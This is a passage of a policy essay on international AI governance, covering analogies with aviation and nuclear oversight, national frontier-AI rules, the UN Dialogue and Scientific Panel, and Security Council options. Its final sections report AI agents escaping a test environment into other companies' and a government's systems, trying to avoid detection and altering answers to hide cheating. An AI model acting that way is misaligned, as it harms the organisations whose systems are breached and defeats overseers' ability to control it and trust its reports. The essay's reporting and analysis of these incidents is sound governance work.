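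A University of Melbourne study with the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. It found that 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems and 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation. The 46 per cent figure cannot show how far trust in AI lags behind trust in aviation, because AI has changed a great deal since the survey and being willing to trust a system is different from judging whether a flight is safe.

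### Nuclear power as the hard case

Nuclear power is very safe when measured by deaths per unit of electricity. Hannah Ritchie, of the research publication Our World in Data, estimated that it causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, roughly the electricity that 150,000 people in the EU use in a year. Coal causes about 25, mostly through air pollution, and gas about 3. The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, but it uses a low estimate for Chernobyl. A critical report in 2006 predicted up to 60,000 eventual cancer deaths from that accident. Nuclear plants had generated about 97,000 terawatt-hours by 2021, so using the higher estimate would raise the rate to roughly 0.6, still well below the rate for gas.

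The public's view is much more divided. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found in March 2026 that 46 per cent of Americans wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest share so far, while 25 per cent wanted less. But 53 per cent opposed building a nuclear plant in their area. Support is higher when people are asked about nuclear plants in general. In a spring 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,085 US adults, 59 per cent favoured more nuclear plants, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2025).

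When Pew Research Center asked supporters of nuclear power for their main reason, 40 per cent said that it was clean or low in carbon, and only 13 per cent said that it was safe. Support has risen largely because people want what nuclear power offers, and these answers give little sign that they think more highly of its regulators.

France and Germany both belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety and follow the same EU nuclear safety law, yet France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, while Germany closed its last three in April 2023. Public attitudes can evidently differ widely under similar rules, since they also depend on politics, memories of Chernobyl and the association with weapons. A defender of Guterres could answer that nuclear accountability was never good enough, since the treaties protect the reactor's maker from most claims and Japan's regulator was too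 close to the industry. That may well be right, but it would make nuclear energy a poor example of trust earned by holding makers to account.

Americans may be even warier of AI data centres. Seven in ten oppose building one in their local area, and 48 per cent of all Americans strongly oppose it, according to Gallup's *Energy* page. However, they may be objecting to noise or higher electricity bills rather than to AI itself.

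### What else made these technologies safer

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) says that regulation and international protocols contributed to a more than thousand-fold improvement in aviation safety. The improvement is real, but jet engines, radar and better weather forecasts arrived over the same decades. Some of the improvement also came, as Downer explains, from manufacturers changing designs slowly and learning from aircraft's long service.

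Thalidomide is better evidence, because countries with different rules faced the same drug at the same time. It injured thousands of children in West Germany, where no regulator had to approve it, and very few in the United States, where Kelsey could hold up the application. The case involves only one drug and one unusually stubborn reviewer, but it shows a regulator preventing harm that the company and its customers had failed to prevent.

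Companies also have their own reasons to be safe, and these are hard to separate from regulation. An airline loses passengers after a rival's crash as well as after its own, so careful firms gain when the law restrains careless ones. This is partly why aviation leaders wanted the 1926 Act. AI companies have a similar interest, but it is weaker if customers cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one or if the harm falls mostly on non-customers.

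Insurers can also encourage safer practice by inspecting businesses and charging more for bad practice, but they are least useful against the largest risks. In 1957 American insurers would cover a nuclear plant for only $60 million, so Congress promised up to a further $500 million of public money and capped total liability. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that some insurers now exclude AI harms because the risks are new, poorly understood and potentially catastrophic. It suggests that audits could supply the data insurers need. If so, insurers would depend on outside inspection and could not replace it.

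Trust may also help to produce accountability. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) reports that participants in an AI policy council treated trust as a condition for people to take up a policy. A regulator that nobody trusts will struggle to get incident reports or public money, however strong its legal powers.

On balance, the evidence supports a weaker claim than Guterres's. Accountability helped make flying and medicines more trustworthy, but it is much less clear that people trust them because their makers were held to account. Nuclear power suggests that a technology's safety and the public's trust in it can remain badly mismatched for decades.

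### How much of a national layer AI has

The United States matters most here because it has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, against about 15 per cent for China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures from the UN Panel's preliminary report and describes current American policy. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or advance clearance.

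The order does not mention testing, and Tanner and colleagues note that the only purpose it gives for the 30 days is identifying which models are covered. The Treasury and two security agencies lead the work. The government's AI testing centre has separate agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release, but it is unclear whether the two arrangements will be linked. No federal rule requires a company to take part in either.

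Bills before Congress would change that. One would require government approval before release. Another, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would forbid companies to release an advanced system unless they joined a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

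Some states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but does not require them to hold a licence. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, the same period the FDA gives drug companies to report serious and unexpected side effects. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

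The EU has the most complete set of powers. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model, but developers do not need its approval before launch.

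Separate rules cover high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants. The EU has deferred those rules, from August 2026 to December 2027 for most uses, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The duties on frontier models remain, but the delay shows that governments can postpone even a binding law when companies and regulators are not ready. EU countries also have until 9 December 2026 to apply a liability directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product will not have to prove that its manufacturer was negligent.

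China comes closest to premarket approval. Since August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the public has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion, a condition that covers most chatbots. The assessment focuses heavily on political and other prohibited content, so it is a weaker test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The rules also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China.

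AI therefore has parts of a national regulatory layer, spread unevenly across jurisdictions. An international body could build on the EU's incident reports or China's registrations. It could not audit an American licensing authority for frontier AI the way ICAO audits the FAA, because the United States has not created one.

### How an analogy can settle the policy in advance

Guterres chose three technologies with working systems of oversight and concluded that AI needs one too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) looked instead at oil and tobacco companies, which misrepresented important data while governments were deciding what to do, and concluded that governments should require transparency early. The report does not accuse AI companies of the same motives, but readers who compare AI to tobacco will still look for different dangers than readers who compare it to aviation.

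Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, from a brain to a weapon to electricity. He mainly warns that choosing one analogy hides the others and the policies they might suggest. For example, if a court compares a chatbot to a search engine, American law may protect its developer from liability for what it writes, but the developer may be liable if the court sees the chatbot as the author of new content. Comparisons with the IAEA or with CERN, the European physics laboratory, likewise bring in assumptions about which problems need an international body and whether states could agree to create one.

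The experimental evidence for this effect is mixed. Maas cites a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing more often than people who read about it as a "virus", though most people in both groups favoured policing. Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 and found no overall effect. Legal categories probably have more influence, because a judge or official has to put a new product into one of them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) calls this the "analogy trap" and describes AI policy moving between product liability, safety regulation and the rules for online platforms without settling on any.

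Critics of one analogy often recommend another. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nuclear controls work because uranium and plutonium are scarce, whereas AI has no ingredient that a few suppliers can withhold for long. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers already move them and rivals will learn to make them. The article recommends the FDA and ICAO as models instead. Those models suit ordinary commercial uses better, but they were not designed for a product that a hostile government might copy or steal.

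Vermeer suggests different forms of governance for different kinds of AI. Nuclear-style control might suit systems that could do great harm, need huge resources and rely on hardware that inspectors can track. The lighter rules of the internet might suit low-risk systems, and the precedent from genetics might suit dangerous ones that many people can build. This approach is sensible, but a model can move from one group to another when its weights leak or training becomes cheaper.

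A comparison can be useful without being close, which is the best reply to the warning about analogies. Hatz's review of 43 studies, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, finds that researchers also use nuclear history to learn what failed and to take ambitious proposals seriously. A failed plan can be instructive because the two technologies differ. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, writes in an article for RWTH Aachen that states adopted the nuclear controls they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones available.

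Policymakers can also borrow a single mechanism without adopting a whole regime. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) takes independent evaluation, compulsory disclosure, liability and information sharing from medicine and aviation as candidates to test in a simulation of the AI industry. *Beyond Training* (2026) favours separating incident reports from liability, as aviation does, and using independent investigators.

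Borrowing a regulatory model from another field works only if the model is described accurately. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) says that aviation rejects manufacturers' own attestations and requires independent certification. That is the principle, but the paper leaves out the delegation of certification work to Boeing's own employees, which failed on the 737 MAX.

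## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Scientific Panel

The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Panel supplies evidence for their discussions. Neither can license, inspect or punish anyone, but their supporters hope that shared facts and regular talks will prepare governments to later agree on binding rules.

### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

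*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) traces the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel to an advisory group that Guterres convened in 2023. In 2024 the group recommended a scientific body and a policy dialogue, and UN members accepted both that September in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. Diplomats negotiated the details from January 2025, and the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August. The Dialogue held its first full session in July 2026, twenty-one months after UN members had agreed to it.

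The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) describes the Dialogue as "a platform to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days. Safe AI systems are one of seven listed subjects, and transparency, accountability and human oversight together make up another. But the overall aim is to advance the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and narrow digital divides between and within countries.

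The two co-chairs write a summary of each session. Governments do not have to agree to it, and it binds nobody. The resolution gives the Dialogue no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and Camelli and de Mooij call it a "non-negotiating format". The UN also gave the Dialogue no new money from the regular budget, so it relies on existing staff and voluntary contributions.

Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. Negotiators made this explicit in a June 2025 draft of the resolution, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The Panel therefore left autonomous weapons and military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technology out of its first report. Restricting them to civilian AI probably made consensus easier.

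### The Geneva session

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN counted 163 national delegations, according to UNOG Newsroom, so at least 30 of its 193 members sent none. Counts of individuals vary more. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with over 60 ministers among the delegations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. Two other large technology meetings took place in the city that week, which may explain part of the difference.

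The sessions covered four themes:

- the opportunities of AI and its wider social, economic and cultural effects
- the divides between countries in access to AI and the capacity to use it
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including how different countries' rules can work together
- human rights, with transparency, accountability and human oversight

Six months of consultations beforehand had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The submissions came from whoever chose to write, so they are not a survey of world opinion. Still, the split is understandable, since most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, and many lack the computing power, data and trained staff to make much use of AI.

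The two priorities overlap more than one would expect from the ranking. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gives an example from Tigrinya, which at least seven million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. Models also produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data. Better data in the local language would therefore be a safety measure for a clinic in northern Ethiopia.

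Governments were also divided over human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, compares their statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. The paper reports very little about where governments might deal with AI's risks to peace and security. It presents wider access to the technology as the recurring theme that could produce commitments. Two of the initiatives that Guterres announced in Geneva serve that aim: a Global Fund for AI and a capacity-building network (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026).

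### Four areas of convergence

The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published their 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN's digital policy office reproduces in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In short:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
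2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Respect for human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must be part of every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring them together.

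Safe AI was one of the four themes in Geneva, but neither "safety" nor "accountability" appears in these four areas. They also omit independent testing of frontier models, reports of serious incidents and compensation for people harmed by AI. They leave open who must protect children and how, and a government could agree with all four areas without changing anything it does.

Five civil society coalitions had asked for much more in July, in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They wanted the Dialogue to lay the basis for binding standards of public accountability. They wanted the summary to adopt a precautionary approach and to name uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend, such as biometric mass surveillance. The third area reflects their concern for human rights and children, but none of the four includes those requests. The co-chairs could not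 fairly have reported agreement on them, because they had heard none.

### New York in May 2027

The next session takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The resolution requires the session's co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, to consult governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". Their job is harder than their predecessors' because governments would have to accept this text themselves, whereas they can ignore a summary that two ambassadors wrote. The text would still only be an input to a review of the Global Digital Compact and to later discussions.

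Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to work towards a "roadmap" with several annexes. The first would be a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds. That looks ambitious, since governments in Geneva could not report convergence on testing. A shared definition of a serious AI incident, with a list of the facts governments should pass on, would be more modest but still useful. The nuclear notification treaty also grew out of non-binding guidelines.

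Under the resolution, the General Assembly will hold the review in its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, and may then decide whether the Dialogue and the Panel continue. The resolution calls the Dialogue annual but names host cities only for 2026 and 2027. Participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise understood the mandate to cover only one more session. The Panel members' three-year terms run until early 2029, so the Panel could outlast the Dialogue, to which it reports.

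### The Panel's members and findings

Guterres recommended forty candidates from an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them to the Panel in February 2026. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve. The forty come from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) reports that the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and two abstentions. About seventy member states did not vote.

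The Panel's preliminary report found that the companies that build frontier models also design most of the methods for evaluating their safety, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. This bears on Guterres's comparison because AI has no standard system of independent assessment like those for medicines and aircraft. The Panel concluded that without one, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Some developers have restricted models that crossed a risk threshold, but they set the thresholds themselves and nobody outside the companies verifies them.

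This supports Guterres's diagnosis that AI lacks the outside checks that aviation and medicine have, but it does not establish that the same checks would work for AI. The Panel counted more than forty types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes of ethics. It found that few of them measure their real-world effects and that the evidence that they work "remains thin".

The Panel also found that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI and adapt their rules. There are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. As an example of the benefits, the Panel described how AI had helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness. The screening saved people's sight because an existing network of clinics could treat the patients who needed care.

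The Panel made no policy recommendations, because the resolution asks for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* adds that the Panel will not set rules or enforce standards. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs also defended the restriction, arguing that recommendations would politicise the evidence. If the Panel backed a licensing system, for instance, governments that opposed licences would have a reason to attack its science. But it is hard to discuss policy without giving advice, and the report comes close to doing so when it says that a balanced approach would combine binding laws with voluntary measures, and when it calls a UN-based platform for continuous talks with developers "one promising option".

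### The dispute over independence

Guterres described the Panel as "fully independent" when he launched its report on 1 July, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the Panel had not shown this. They pointed out that the Panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave or any conditions. The Panel had not published its members' individual interests. The office that serves as its secretariat also has its own policy mandate.

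The critics' other complaints concern the science. The resolution's backers wanted a body that would record disagreement as well as consensus, but the report presents a "broad consensus" and notes only that no member need endorse every point. Readers cannot tell which findings the forty experts disagreed on. The Panel also warned against relying on developers' own assessments, but the critics wrote that it relied on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or groups close to them. They asked why frontier AI and catastrophic risk got so much more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems.

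Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this is evidence that donors or companies had captured the Panel. They want the Panel to publish its members' interests, explain how it settles disagreements and set up a conflict-of-interest committee. They also want donors to pay into a common pool. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory group that proposed the Panel.

Neither the Panel nor the UN appears to have published a reply. The charge about governments is easier to answer from the existing documents than the one about industry. Members serve in a personal capacity, the resolution gives governments no power to approve the text, and the Panel states that it had full discretion over the content. On industry, the resolution requires members to disclose financial and other conflicts when nominated and throughout their service, but not to publish them, so the public has to trust that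 someone has reviewed the disclosures. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, as Tucker and colleagues note. The Panel could do the same without a new resolution.

The complaint about evidence is harder to address. Developers control access to their models, so a panel that refused their data could say much less about the newest models. The panel could, however, mark which findings rest on a company's own tests.

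### Shared understanding or the lowest common denominator

The best argument for the Dialogue is that it includes many governments that had no part in earlier discussions. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main talks on AI governance. A treaty drafted without them would probably look designed to benefit the countries that drafted it. The Dialogue lets a small state hear the evidence, learn what other countries have tried and form a position before anyone asks it to sign a treaty. Several participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance.

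Hickok and colleagues go further and see the UN's new bodies as part of a growing convergence on governance based on human rights. The statements in Geneva are hard to reconcile with this view, since whole groups of countries did not mention human rights. The convergence is clearer on capacity and access, which most governments had asked for.

The opposing view is that a forum open to everyone can agree only on what nobody objects to. De Mooij, in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), thinks both views are partly right, because the UN's universal membership gives it legitimacy but also makes it hard for countries to get beyond "the lowest common denominator". The four areas of convergence are good evidence of that difficulty.

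But broad membership can be only part of the explanation. ICAO's membership is just as broad, yet under its founding treaty a smaller council votes on binding standards and members can opt out. The Dialogue has no votes, smaller council or opt-out, so a text that needs governments' agreement can go only as far as the most reluctant government will allow. The General Assembly could choose different procedures for a later body without excluding anyone.

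### What followed the first climate reports

Climate change is the obvious precedent for setting up a scientific panel before negotiating a treaty. Two UN agencies created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and it published its first assessment in 1990. That December the General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a convention. Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, three and a half years after the IPCC first met. The convention entered into force in March 1994.

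That is fast for a treaty with nearly universal membership. The IPCC was only part of the reason, because a severe drought in the United States in 1988 and the deadline of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro also pushed governments to act. But the IPCC gave negotiators from rich and poor countries a common account of the problem, and the AI Panel is meant to do roughly the same.

The convention required governments to report their emissions and adopt policies to limit them, but it set no binding targets. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for developed countries only. Governments adopted it in 1997, and it entered into force in February 2005, more than sixteen years after the IPCC's first meeting. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was far off its target. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government chooses its own target. Carbon dioxide emissions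 from fossil fuels were more than 60 per cent higher in 2024 than in 1990.

The precedent supports the first half of the optimists' argument much better than the second. A scientific panel can help to produce a framework treaty within a few years, but limits that bind the largest emitters have proved far harder to achieve, even with overwhelming evidence. At the same pace, counting from the Panel's appointment in February 2026, governments would adopt a framework treaty on AI around mid-2029, and binding limits would take effect for some countries in 2042.

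The two panels also differ in how much influence governments have over their work. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. Tucker and colleagues regard this as the IPCC's most serious independence problem, but it also makes it awkward for governments to dispute the science they have approved when they negotiate. During the talks on resolution 79/325, developing countries argued for a loose channel through which governments could guide the AI Panel, and richer countries firmly opposed it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. As a result, the AI Panel can write more freely than the IPCC, but governments can more easily disown its findings.

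The AI Panel also works much faster than the IPCC. An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, whereas the Panel published its preliminary report less than five months after its appointment and must report every year. It needs that speed because a six-year-old assessment of AI would be badly out of date. But the schedule leaves outside scientists less time to check drafts, which makes the missing account of the Panel's methods more serious.

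The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, may be a better model for what a scientific panel can do once governments have agreed to be bound. Experts reassess the science at least every four years. The parties can then vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds all of them without a new ratification. Ozone was an easier problem because a small number of companies made most of the chemicals and substitutes were feasible. The AI Panel could supply the same kind of regular assessment, but there is no AI treaty that governments could update in response.

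There is also no committee to write binding rules on AI. The General Assembly gave climate negotiators their mandate four months after the IPCC finished its first assessment. The Dialogue has no comparable mandate, and the Assembly's first scheduled opportunity to give it one is the review that begins after September 2027.

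## The Security Council and frontier AI

The Security Council can write a binding rule itself without waiting for the 2027 review, and it has sometimes done so quickly. In September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it ordered every UN member to pass new laws on terrorist financing.

The Security Council's power to bind states rests on Article 25 of the UN Charter, which obliges members to carry out its decisions, and on Chapter VII, which covers enforcement. Within that chapter, Article 39 requires the Council to find at least a threat to the peace before it gives orders. Article 41 says the non-military measures it may then impose "may include" cutting trade and communications, among other examples. In 1995 the appeals judges of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that this list was not complete. A paragraph in a resolution that begins "Decides that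 all States shall" creates a duty, while one that begins "Calls upon" usually does not.

The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, and no court regularly reviews the Council's findings. In September 2014 the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat, although no government or armed group had caused it. The Council could probably make the same finding about AI if enough members wanted to.

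The veto is a much bigger obstacle, but a permanent member that dislikes a text can abstain, and the text still passes if it gets nine votes. The sponsors of an AI resolution would therefore need the United States and China only to tolerate it, which is easier than winning their support.

### Two resolutions that ordered every state to legislate

The United States drafted resolution 1373, and the Council adopted it unanimously on 28 September 2001 in a meeting that lasted about five minutes. It required all 189 UN members to make funding terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets without delay, deny terrorists a safe haven, and report within 90 days to a committee of all fifteen Council members. Many of these duties came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing, which then had only four of the twenty-two ratifications it needed to enter into force.

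Every member eventually sent a first report, and most changed their laws. But the resolution did not define terrorism, so governments wrote their own definitions, and some used them against political opponents. Much of the pressure to comply came from outside the UN. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, publicly lists countries with weak controls, which makes foreign banks wary of doing business there. In 2022 the task force reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still did not use them effectively.

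The Security Council adopted resolution 1540, again unanimously, on 28 April 2004, seven months after President George W. Bush proposed it to the General Assembly in September 2003. The five permanent members negotiated it privately for most of that time. Meanwhile, A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, admitted selling weapons technology abroad. The main arms treaties were written to restrain governments rather than private actors, and Khan's network had exploited that gap. The resolution requires every state to outlaw the making, possession, transfer or use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors, and to secure related materials and control exports.

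Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, argued that the Council had no right to legislate for the world. It voted for the resolution anyway and passed an export-control law that September. States' first reports were due in October 2004, but eight of the UN's 193 members still hadn't sent one by the end of 2022. The committee that reads the reports can offer help but can't punish anyone. It has found particularly large gaps in how states secure biological materials.

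### The dispute over legislating

Lawyers disputed whether the Charter allowed any of this. Matthew Happold, an international lawyer, argued in 2003 that resolution 1373 exceeded the Council's powers because it laid down general rules with no end date, whereas Chapter VII was meant for particular crises. India objected in the 2004 debate that fifteen states were making rules that should be negotiated as treaties, a process in which every country can take part and none is bound without its consent. A permanent member can also help impose a law on everyone else and then veto any action over its own failure to comply.

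Stefan Talmon, also an international lawyer, argued in 2005 that Articles 39 and 41 are broad enough to let the Council make general rules, provided the rules are necessary and proportionate to the threat. The Council has since used this power again, notably in 2014, when it ordered states to make it a crime to travel abroad to join a terrorist group. Few governments now refuse to comply on the ground that the Council exceeded its powers.

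The objection would be stronger for AI because a resolution would regulate a lawful industry. Almost all governments want AI, while hardly any defend terrorist financing. The countries that had no part in earlier AI talks would also have good reason to resent a rule written by fifteen governments, only a few of which have frontier developers.

### What a resolution on AI could require

Resolution 1540 already covers part of the problem. It requires states to outlaw helping a non-state actor to make a biological weapon, whether the help comes from a chemist or through a chatbot. A new resolution could add duties that apply before anyone tries. For example, it could order every state to:

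1. require developers to test their most capable models for specified dangers, such as help with biological weapons, before releasing them
2. require developers to protect the weights of models that fail those tests from theft
3. make developers report serious incidents to a national authority within a fixed time, and have that authority warn any other country affected
4. set penalties for breaches, and report to a Council committee within six months on the laws it has passed

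This approach would need no new agency and would reach companies through national law. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which can include a business as well as a terrorist group. But a government could try to exempt its own developers by saying that they act under its authority, so the AI resolution would have to name developers explicitly.

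Keeping the list of dangers up to date would be harder. The Council could have a committee do this, as it does with sanctions lists, so that each change would not need a new resolution. But sanctions committees normally decide by consensus, which in effect gives each of the fifteen members a veto.

### The meeting of 23 September 2026

The United Kingdom first put AI on the Council's agenda in 2023, as David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, recalled in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, a September 2025 speech to the Council. The Council has discussed AI since then, but the meeting that France convened on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

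The meeting followed a summer of AI incidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister said an OpenAI agent had also got into a government health statistics database. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' systems during tests. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said the British government's own testers had also had such a case. He described a common pattern in which people set an agent a task, left it alone for hours or days, and found that it had acted in ways they had not anticipated.

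Bengio told the Council that the agents had tried to avoid being caught and had altered answers to hide their cheating. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that a person who behaved this way would be committing crimes. He accused the companies of admitting catastrophic risks without offering convincing solutions, and rejected their explanation that competition forces them to continue. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," Stanciuc quotes him as saying. Each company can slow down, but it cannot make its rivals follow, which is the best reason to take the matter to governments.

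Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that people "could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could*). He said companies should build a system only if they have strong evidence that they can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. That is a demanding standard, but unless a regulator judges the evidence, each company decides for itself whether it has met it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of misuse, especially to make biological weapons, and of loss of control if capabilities grow faster than developers' ability to manage them.

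Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, was the most sceptical of the briefers, although his company had been the victim. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he thought the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the rest. He also warned against making decisions out of fear. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to fight off the attack because comparable American tools were more restricted, he said in Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More* (2026). His company has a commercial interest in openness, but the example presents a difficulty for the Council, because a rule that made every developer block help with hacking could also have blocked the help Hugging Face used to defend itself.

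France's case for the Council's jurisdiction was narrower than the briefers' warnings. France argued that AI makes dual-use (both peaceful and harmful) expertise easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). For biological and chemical weapons, this is a sound basis for a finding under Article 39, since the Council called their spread a threat to the peace in resolution 1540. The argument fits the summer's incidents less well, because no terrorist or hostile government had sent the OpenAI agents and nobody suggested that the break-ins brought any two countries closer to war. The Council would need a worse incident or a broader reading of Article 39 to act on loss of control.

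### Support for talks and willingness to be bound

A government can want the UN to discuss AI without wanting it to make rules. In the General Assembly's debate that month, 128 of the 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five four years earlier. The permanent members disagree a good deal about how the talks should go, but none appears to have proposed a binding Council resolution on frontier AI.

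The United States is the most openly opposed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At a summit in New Delhi in February, he had said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The day before the Council met, Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's position with that of Xi Jinping, China's president. Even if it is isolated, the United States can veto a Council resolution that the other fourteen members support. It does accept some commitments between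 governments, including a narrow arrangement with China on AI incidents.

China sounds much more favourable. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the September meeting that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and that states should soon form a global framework with broad consensus (speech in Chinese in Xinhua, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类*, 2026). But a framework that needs broad consensus cannot bind China against its will, and Fu did not propose that the Council write it.

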